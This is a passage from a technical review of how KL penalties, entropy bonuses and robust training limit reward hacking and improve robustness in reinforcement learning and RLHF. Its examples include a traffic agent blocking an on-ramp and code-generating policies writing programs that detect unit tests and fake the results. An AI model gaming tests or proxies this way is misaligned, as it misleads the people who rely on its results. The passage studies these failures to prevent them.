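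With the biased reward, the soft agent picks the wrong action 73% of the time at α = 1 and 55% of the time at α = 5. Raising the temperature also makes an agent with the correct reward less reliable, and at α = 5 it picks the right action only 55% of the time. No temperature makes the right action more likely than the wrong one under the biased reward, because a soft policy always gives higher probability to actions with higher estimated values.

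If a bias favors the worse action by less than the gap between the two actions' true rewards, the ordinary agent's choice doesn't change, but the soft agent picks the worse action more often. For example, when training adds 0.5 to the worse action's reward, the ordinary agent still picks the better action every time, while the soft agent at α = 1 picks it 62% of the time, down from 73%.

Whether hedging is worthwhile depends on whether the designer cares more about the worst case or the average. If there is a 20% chance that the larger bias is present, the ordinary agent earns 0.8 on average, while the soft agent earns 0.64 at α = 1 and 0.53 at α = 5. Randomness raises the worst case from 0 to 0.27 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = 5, but it lowers the average as long as the reward is more likely to be right than wrong.

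### When the reference policy is a trained model

A uniform policy is a poor starting point for telling good actions from bad ones, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a better one. People compare a language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains on the predicted reward. Developers usually subtract from this reward α times the KL divergence between the language model and its version before this training.

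If we treat a whole response y as one action, the soft policy is

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(U(y)/α) / Z

where π₀ is the earlier model, U is the learned reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If U varies by at most B over all responses, Z is at least exp(U_min/α), so no response can become more than exp(B/α) times as likely as before. With B = 1 and α = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A group of responses with a total probability of one in a million then ends up with at most 2.2%, however badly the reward model overrates them. At α = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, and the limit disappears.

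This protection needs a bounded reward and works only for responses that the earlier model rarely gives. The entropy bonus provides no comparable protection for text, because the uniform policy makes a string of random words as likely as any sensible answer of the same length.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where the reward error is unbounded. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. The paper writes the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true value and X is the error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

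If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under π₀, then some policy provably has an average reward above any chosen number and a KL divergence from π₀ below any chosen positive number. Such a policy can be built by moving a small amount of probability, about c/t, onto responses with rewards above a threshold t. For any fixed c, the average reward rises by at least about c, while the KL divergence goes to zero as t grows.

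For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Moving 0.1% of the probability onto responses with errors above 10,000 raises the average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.02. Moving 0.001% onto responses with errors above a million raises it by the same amount, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the reward were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 would allow a rise of at most 0.2.

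The true value V hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues show that if V is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence approaches zero has an average true value no higher than the original model's in the limit, even as its learned reward U goes to infinity. Raising the temperature α does not help, because the average of exp(U/α) is infinite for every α, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence grow during training, which could also raise the true value. Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules out the problem, but it can leave a trading agent, for instance, with no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

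*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that the effect of an error depends on its distribution. Normally distributed errors that are independent of the goal have only a weak effect. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top-scoring options, those with higher scores tend to have lower true values.

To see which kind of error real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 short responses from a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's results on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best example they found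 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. This suggests light tails, although no search can cover the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

### Light tails are not enough

If the error is light-tailed and also independent of the true value under π₀, a soft policy can absorb it completely. The factor exp(U/α) splits into exp(V/α) and exp(X/α). With independence, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so the responses are as good as if the agent had trained on V at the same temperature. Kwa and colleagues prove the related result that, if V has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as α goes to 0. (With exponential tails the soft policy exists only above some temperature, so the limit needs lighter ones.)

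The error still increases the policy's KL divergence from π₀. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the KL divergence at a fixed temperature is five times what it would be without the error. If developers fix the KL divergence instead, they get only 45% of the improvement they would get without the error.

Independence is a strong assumption, and it does not follow from having an unbiased reward model. Kwa and colleagues give an example where V is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. It averages to zero for every value of V, yet strong optimisation favours the middling responses, because only they can get lucky. (They give the limit of V under this optimisation as 0. It should be 1, since the best of the middling responses need the least luck,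 but either way V stops improving.)

The table shows the soft policy's average true value, calculated for this case and for one where the same error affects only poor responses, with V between −2 and −1. The original model's average is 0.

| Temperature | No error, or independent error | Error on middling responses | Error on poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
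| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.49 | −0.60 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 0.72 | −1.18 |

When the errors are on poor responses, the strength of the KL penalty determines whether the policy ends up better or worse than the original. It is clearly better at α = 1 and clearly worse at α = 0.5. The error is light-tailed and unbiased in both rows, so a designer can't tell from these properties whether a given temperature will improve the policy or make it worse.

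*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reports that dependence between the goal and the error does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect when both are light-tailed. The last column suggests that this cannot hold for every kind of dependence. With heavy-tailed errors, Majka and El-Mhamdi find an example where optimising too hard lowers the true value.

Dependence between error and true reward may also explain a gap between theory and practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier found that true performance eventually fell as they optimised small reward models harder. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, which would rule out this decline if error and true reward were independent. They suspect that the responses a reward model overrates most are also bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so far.

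### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Every column improved at α = 2 because, at high temperatures, the gain in true value is roughly the covariance of U and V under π₀, divided by α. A learned reward that correlates positively with the true one therefore helps at first, whatever its tails look like, as long as the soft policy exists.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build their theory on the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward. They reject the assumption of a bounded error because, in many realistic cases, the two rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. They call a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. They define reward hacking as the case where optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

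In their traffic simulation, for example, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes, which are correlated under normal driving. But the agent that maximises average speed blocks the on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic flowing freely and prevents the cars on the ramp from ever reaching their destinations.

A proxy can do harm even when it correlates strongly with the true value. In the table above, the proxy with errors on poor responses does harm at low temperatures despite a correlation of 0.80, while the one with errors on middling responses does not, even though its correlation is only 0.52.

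Laidlaw and colleagues get a guarantee by replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence. They write d(s,a) for how often the agent visits a state and takes an action there, and d₀(s,a) for the same frequency under the base policy. Then

χ² = Σ ( d(s,a) − d₀(s,a) )² / d₀(s,a)

With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, their theorem states that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √((1−r²)χ²) )

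The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain has variance 1−r² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visit frequencies can raise the average of this part by at most the square root in the formula. The theorem requires finite variances, a known correlation, and an agent that does only what the base policy sometimes does. The error does not have to be bounded, light-tailed or independent.

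The χ² divergence also penalizes the heavy-tailed trick. Moving 0.1% of the probability onto responses that had a probability of 10⁻¹² produces a KL divergence of only 0.02, but a χ² divergence of a million. Its square root is 1,000, so the penalty outweighs the proxy gain of 15 unless the correlation is almost perfect.

However, the proxy gain is at most √χ², so the guaranteed gain is at most 0.5√χ² for r = 0.8 and 0.15√χ² for r = 0.3. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero, so it guarantees no improvement.

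They also prove that for every such r and every penalty on action probabilities, including KL, there is a task where a policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but worse on the true reward. When the base policy is uniform, this result covers the entropy bonus. These penalties can fail because small changes to many actions can add up. In their simulation of a diabetes patient, an agent that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's action probabilities, but the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. A penalty on visit frequencies detects this change. A chatbot that gives a single response makes only one decision, so the two kinds of penalty are the same for it.

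Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on five tasks, with five training runs for each setting. In the language-model task, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
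| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| χ² on visit frequencies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

The KL penalty prevented the disaster in every task, even though it has no guarantee. In the pandemic and glucose tasks it kept the agent about where it started, while the penalty on visit frequencies also allowed real improvement. These results are for the best penalty weight, which the researchers chose using the true reward. A designer who does not know the true reward cannot tune the weight this way.

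### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the same assumption into a game. The adversary may pick any reward whose correlation with the proxy is r, and the agent maximises its return in the worst case. Any such reward, in standard units, is r times the proxy plus √(1−r²) times something uncorrelated with it. The adversary's best choice lowers the reward wherever the agent's visits have increased for reasons that the proxy does not explain. If g is the gain in proxy reward, the worst-case gain is

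r·g − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This is the exact minimum, so it is never below the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. For r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and g = 0.8, the exact minimum is 0.28 and their bound is 0.25.

Liu, Sun and Zheng compared their max-min training with ORPO, the algorithm that Laidlaw and colleagues use to penalise visit frequencies. They used the same five tasks with five runs each, and scaled the rewards so that the reference policy scores 0.

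| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Gridworld | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Max-min training greatly improves the worst case in most tasks, but it earns less true reward in three of the five. Its worst case is below zero in all five, so the theory does not guarantee that any of these agents beats the reference policy. True reward improved where it did because the true reward was much more favorable than the worst-case one.

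Part of the problem is that a correlation constraint allows absurd rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore also tried an adversary that can only change the weights of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. In the worst case over these weights, agents trained against this adversary scored 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When the true reward used features missing from training, the worst-case scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

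The assumed correlation, r, also has to be about right. In the traffic task, the reference policy's true reward is −1,004 before scaling. Agents trained with r = 0.3 and 0.4 did better, at −750 and −733. Agents trained with r = 0.1, 0.2 or any tested value from 0.5 to 0.8 did worse than the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng choose r by the worst-case return, which avoids using the true reward, but they measure that return at the same r used in training.

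### Checkers that make mistakes

Some language models train on rewards from an automatic checker, such as unit tests for generated code. The reward is 0 or 1, so its error is bounded, but a weak test may pass wrong programs or fail correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes such a checker by J, the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. Random mistakes average out over many samples, leaving an average reward that is higher by J for correct answers than for wrong ones.

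They study Group Relative Policy Optimization, which samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their main analysis leaves out the KL penalty. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, σ(p) the standard deviation of the reward and η the learning rate, then

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1−p)²

If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear and a noisy checker only slows this down, but if J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming tasks for two epochs, with errors deliberately added to the rewards. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

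With a KL penalty, checker noise also affects the policy that training converges to. This soft policy multiplies the original model's odds of a correct answer by exp(J/α). For example, if the original model is right 20% of the time and α = 0.1, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.25 × exp(10J).

| J | Accuracy without penalty, in the limit | Accuracy of the soft policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.98% |
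| 0.5 | 100% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 40% |
| −0.2 | 0% | 3% |

The penalty costs a lot of accuracy when the checker is barely informative, and it saves little when the checker is misleading.

A soft policy is more useful against a rare exploit. Rad and colleagues use a single J in their analysis, which assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Suppose the checker passes 90% of correct programs and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but always passes programs that detect the tests and fake the results. If the original model writes such a program once in 10,000 attempts, J is still about 0.8 at the start. Without a penalty, the fakes slowly come to dominate because they have the highest pass rate. At α = 0.1, the soft policy produces fakes 0.14% of the time and correct programs 99.7% of the time. At α = 0.01, it produces fakes 92% of the time.

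## Whether trained agents show the robustness

The guarantees so far apply to policies that optimise their objective exactly. A trained network only approximates such a policy, and experimenters usually choose disturbances for their realism, so the disturbances may fall outside a theorem's uncertainty set. An agent's success under a disturbance therefore supports a theorem only if the disturbance is in the set and nothing else about the training explains the success.

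### The original simulations

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine tested their claims on simulated robots. They trained each agent in one environment, then changed something before or during the test.

| Change | Task | Agents compared | Size of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body masses | Three walking, running or hopping robots | SAC at a small and a large α, and two robust methods | 5 seeds, 30 episodes each | Large α matched or beat the robust methods |
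| New obstacle | Arm pushes a puck to a goal | α = 0.01 and α = 0.00001 | 100 episodes | Higher α often got past, lower α almost never did |
| Displaced button | Arm presses a button | α = 10 and α = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10 episodes | Higher α was more robust |
| Puck shoved after 20 steps | Arm pushes a puck to a goal | SAC at several α | 100 episodes per agent and distance | Only the largest α tolerated large shoves |
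| Hole moved by 1.5 or 2 cm | Arm inserts a peg | With and without entropy | Worst displacement found by search | Only the agent trained with entropy succeeded |

The two robust methods in the mass test train an agent against an adversary that interferes with its actions. They build on DDPG, an algorithm older than SAC, so SAC might have done well for reasons unrelated to entropy. To check, Eysenbach and Levine gave the robust methods networks as large as SAC's, a second value network, or five times as much exploration noise. These changes made little difference overall, although with larger networks one of the methods did best on the hopping robot at high masses. The comparison between a small and a large α is better evidence about the effect of entropy, because both agents used SAC.

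The benefit appeared only at relatively large temperatures, but what counts as large depends on the task's rewards: 0.01 for pushing the puck and 10 for pressing the button. According to *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, SAC's automatic tuning typically starts with a large temperature and lowers it as the policy becomes more deterministic. A designer who relies on this tuning may therefore miss the benefit.

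The agents' success under the changed dynamics does not follow from Theorem 4.2. The robot simulators are deterministic, so none of the changed dynamics belongs to the theorem's uncertainty set. The theorem also requires training on the pessimistic reward r̄, which the paper's description of the experiments does not mention. In the pushing task, the standard reward consists entirely of penalties, so the log r term in r̄ would be undefined.

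### Many routes or many attempts

In the obstacle test, three 3-cm-wide blocks stood across the line from the puck's starting point to the goal. Every episode began in the same state, so the nearly deterministic agent pushed the puck along almost the same route 100 times. Its 100 episodes therefore provide little more evidence than one. It might have succeeded every time if the blocks had stood a few centimetres to the side. The agent with more entropy used many routes, some of which led past the obstacle.

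According to the paper's main text, the standard agent in this test is TD3, which has no entropy bonus. But according to the appendix, it runs the same SAC code as the other agent, with a tiny temperature. If the appendix is right, the two agents differ only in temperature, so the test isolates the effect of entropy.

For the peg, a search algorithm looked for the displacement that hurt each policy most. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small, and both failed when it was larger than 2 cm. In between, only the agent trained with entropy succeeded.

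An episode lasted up to 200 steps and ended as soon as the peg was in the hole, so an agent that moves randomly near the hole gets many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. A deterministic agent that misses may repeat the same mistake. Random search could therefore explain part of the result, but it would help less if a failed attempt damaged the peg.

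In the button test, the researchers shifted the button's observed position, according to the appendix, although the main text describes moving the box that holds the button. The test therefore measures how well the agent tolerates wrong observations, which neither theorem covers. This makes it less relevant to changed dynamics than the main text suggests.

Eysenbach and Levine tested whether adding noise to an ordinary agent gives the same benefit. Their two-dimensional navigation task had penalized regions and an L-shaped obstacle that appeared only after training. Gaussian noise let the ordinary agent get around the obstacle but also pushed it into the penalized regions. The soft policy moved precisely near those regions and more randomly later in the episode.

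Adding noise of constant size after training is therefore a poor substitute for an entropy bonus. Adding it during training might work better, because the agent would learn to allow for it, but the navigation test does not include an agent trained this way.

### Scoring agents on the worst-case reward

Eysenbach and Levine also tested reward robustness on four standard control tasks, with five seeds each. They compared SAC with SVG-0, which learns a stochastic policy without an entropy bonus, and with fictitious play, which trains against adversarial rewards. SAC and SVG-0 both earned high returns on the ordinary reward. Only SAC scored well on the worst-case reward, which subtracts the logarithm of the action's probability from the ordinary reward.

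This disturbance does come from the theorem's set, but the test is close to circular. By the duality, a policy's average worst-case reward is its ordinary reward plus its entropy bonus, which is what SAC trains to maximise. An agent can therefore score badly just because its actions are precise. With α = 0.2, halving the standard deviation of a six-joint robot's actions lowers its score by 0.83 per step, or 832 over 1,000 steps, even if the robot moves just as well as before. The experiment confirms that SAC optimises its objective, but it does not show how the agent would perform under a reward error that a designer might make.

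*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* ran a similar test on its simpler version of SAC, which leaves future entropy bonuses out of the values. At a fixed α of 0.1, this version also did well under the worst-case reward, as measured by the gap between the ordinary return and the worst-case return. That gap equals −α times the policy's total entropy, so a small gap shows only that the policy stayed random.

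The paper's obstacle test is more informative. It recreates the navigation task with the L-shaped obstacle in an 8 × 8 area. The agent earns reward for getting closer to the goal and loses 1 each time it enters a costly region. The best possible return without the obstacle is about 10.3. With the obstacle, and with actions sampled from the trained policies, SAC averaged 9.46 over 500 episodes and the simpler version 9.68.

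The difference is small and comes from one task, which the paper calls preliminary evidence. Still, the agent got around the obstacle without seeking out states with high future entropy, which weakens any explanation based on the full maximum-entropy objective. The test did not include an agent trained without entropy, so it cannot show how much the remaining randomness helped.

### Noisy observations in chaotic systems

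The lower bounds for rewards and dynamics do not cover noisy observations, but entropy may help with them in another way. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained agents to control two chaotic systems, in which small differences grow quickly. One was the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of convection. The other was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable patterns such as flame fronts.

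The researchers used PPO at five entropy levels, including zero, and trained ten agents per level on each system. The agents trained on exact observations, for one million steps on the Lorenz system and two million on the other. The researchers then added Gaussian noise of three strengths to the observations and measured how much each agent's cost rose as a fraction of its cost without noise.

Adding some entropy reduced this loss in both systems, but the effect of adding more differed between them, even with the same algorithm and the same kind of noise. In the Lorenz system, agents kept becoming more robust as the entropy level rose. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, robustness improved up to an intermediate level and then declined, most clearly at the highest level.

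The measure can make agents that control the system poorly look more robust. If noise raises one agent's cost from 10 to 15 and another's from 20 to 25, the relative losses are 50% and 25%. The second agent looks more robust, although its cost is higher both with and without noise.

In these experiments, the entropy bonus fell steadily to zero over the first quarter of training. Every agent optimised the ordinary objective after that, so the final policies were not trained for the worst case that an entropy bonus represents. Early entropy must have led the training to different solutions, whether through broader exploration or easier optimisation.

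Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for the difference inside the networks. One of their measures is the product of the norms of the layers in the network that computes the average action. With common activation functions and the right choice of norm, this product is an upper limit on how fast the average action can change with the observation. If the product is 10, an observation error of 0.1 can move the average action by at most 1, and halving the product halves that limit.

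The product followed the robustness results fairly closely. In the Lorenz system it tended to fall as entropy rose, while in the other system it fell and then rose again at the highest entropy level. This fits the idea that early entropy leads to smoother policies, which react less to noise. But the evidence is a correlation across five entropy levels, and the researchers did not change the norms directly to test whether robustness changed as a result.

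They also measured Fisher information, which here describes how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to small changes in the network's weights. The less robust agents tended to have more extreme values. But for a Gaussian policy like theirs, Fisher information is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the actions. Doubling σ cuts it to a quarter without making the average action any smoother, so a low value can come from a smooth policy or just from a random one.

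### Blocked routes, scattered obstacles and moved goals

Ashlag and colleagues compared agents trained without entropy, with action entropy, and with state entropy. They trained 25 agents of each type and tested each agent for 200 episodes. For each kind of entropy, they used the largest weight that reduced performance in the original environment by less than 5%. This rule is realistic because a designer can apply it without knowing what will change later.

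The first set of tests used an empty 8 × 8 grid, where the agent learned to go from the top left corner to the bottom right. After training, the researchers made one of three changes:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A wall six squares long in a random column | State entropy clearly did best |
| Walls on seven random squares | Both kinds of entropy helped, and action entropy did slightly better |
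| The goal at a random position | Action entropy helped, and state entropy helped more |

The pattern fits the theory's distinction between small changes spread over many states and large changes concentrated in a few. An agent that varies its actions can step around a single blocked square, but a long wall may require a different route from the start. However, the results do not test the lower bound for changed dynamics, because that bound does not cover walls that cut the agent off from states it used to visit.

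The moved goal comes closer to being covered by a theorem, because the set of rewards for state entropy can include it. If the grid has 64 states and the goal gives a reward of 1, moving the reward to another square requires a budget of only 0.017 at α = 1. However, an agent that reaches the original goal in 15 steps averages a reward of about 0.009 per step at γ = 0.99. Subtracting the budget gives a negative guarantee, which every agent meets because rewards are never below zero. The agents that found the moved goal succeeded because they visited more of the grid.

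Even random movement eventually finds a goal, so which agent looks best can depend on the time limit. Ashlag and colleagues therefore reported success rates for every episode length. With the long wall, state entropy kept its advantage at every length.

They also repeated the pushing task with a wall of three 3-cm blocks, in a slightly different place from Eysenbach and Levine's wall. Again, every episode started from the same state. Agents trained with state entropy were substantially more robust, while those trained with only action entropy mostly kept to one route and often failed. In Eysenbach and Levine's version, by contrast, agents trained with action entropy used many routes.

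The two experiments differ in too many ways for the second to refute the first. Ashlag and colleagues used PPO with a memory and capped the entropy weight according to its effect on performance. PPO also normally applies the entropy bonus only in the policy update, so its agents do not seek future entropy as SAC's do. The navigation test in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* suggests that this difference may not matter much, but its task was easier. At the least, training with action entropy does not reliably produce agents that use several routes.

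Ashlag and colleagues varied how many runs they used for each entropy estimate while keeping the total at 32 per batch. With only four runs per estimate, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over action entropy. Performance in the original environment hardly changed, so a designer would notice the problem only by testing the agent under a disturbance. Raising the weight on state entropy improved success with the wall at first, but the benefit then levelled off.

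The agents trained with state entropy also had some action entropy, because training was unstable without it. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained these agents for two million more steps with state entropy alone. Their actions became much less random, but they succeeded about as often with the wall. Much of the action randomness was therefore unnecessary once the agents had learned to use different routes.

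### Soft Actor-Critic against its robust version

If the entropy bonus already gave enough protection against changed dynamics, adding an explicit worst case to SAC should make little difference. Cui and colleagues compared plain SAC with DR-SAC on five control tasks, averaging the test results over 50 episodes. DR-SAC adds an adversary limited by a KL ball. Both algorithms learned from the same fixed set of one million transitions per task, so neither could benefit from exploring more.

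| Task | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | DR-SAC did 35% better than SAC |
| Cart and pole | Observation noise with standard deviation 0.2 or 0.3 | DR-SAC earned over 75% more than SAC |
| Lunar lander | Engine power changed by 20% | DR-SAC earned 240, all others under 180 |
| Lunar lander | Engine power reduced by 30% | DR-SAC earned 9.8 times as much as SAC |
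| Running robot | Joint damping changed by up to 50% | DR-SAC stayed above 6,300, SAC fell below 5,950 |

The factor of 9.8 is less impressive than it sounds because rewards in the lunar lander task can be negative, and a ratio becomes very large when one agent's average is close to zero. The result at 20% is easier to interpret, because DR-SAC earned the same 240 there as in the original environment. On the running robot, the most complex of the five tasks, the gap was only about 6%.

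Cui and colleagues also tried several values for the adversary's budget and kept the one that performed best under disturbances. Plain SAC has no such budget to tune, so the comparison somewhat favours DR-SAC. A designer who cannot foresee the disturbance might choose a worse budget and see a smaller gain.

DR-SAC's guarantee does not cover these disturbances either. Its adversary can only change the probabilities of next states that the generative model produces, and a longer pendulum leads to next states that the model may never have generated. The adversary makes the agent more cautious about actions whose predicted outcomes include bad states, and this caution also helped with changes the guarantee does not cover. Generating several next states could also smooth the value estimates, which might account for part of the gain.

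DR-SAC and plain SAC both use the entropy bonus, so comparing them cannot show whether entropy helps. The comparison shows only that plain SAC, as trained here, left considerable room for improvement. DR-SAC also needed more computation, taking 36 minutes to train on the lunar lander compared with 16 for SAC.

### Randomness during the test and learning during training

An entropy bonus can help through random actions during the test or through what the agent learns in training. If the trained agent stops acting randomly, the benefit should remain only if some of it came from training.

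In the obstacle tests with a fixed start, randomness during the test was probably essential. A deterministic agent in a deterministic simulator repeats the same route in every episode, so it cannot succeed in some episodes and fail in others. In *Viability of Future Actions*, however, the agents took only their most likely action before the noise was added, and those trained at higher temperatures still coped better. The results on chaotic systems also suggest that agents learned some robustness in training, since the entropy bonus had disappeared long before training ended.

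If the benefit comes from training, entropy may not be the only way to get it. An agent could learn about the same states from random starting positions, noisy actions or a broader data set. Comparisons between algorithms, such as Zhang and colleagues' tests of SAC and PPO, do not establish whether entropy is needed.

Fixed data sets like those Cui and colleagues used would allow a more direct test. One could train SAC on the same data at several temperatures, which would remove differences in exploration, and then test each agent both with sampled actions and with its most likely action. If an advantage appeared only with sampled actions, it would come from randomness during the test. If the advantage remained with the most likely action, entropy would have changed what the agent learned from the same data.
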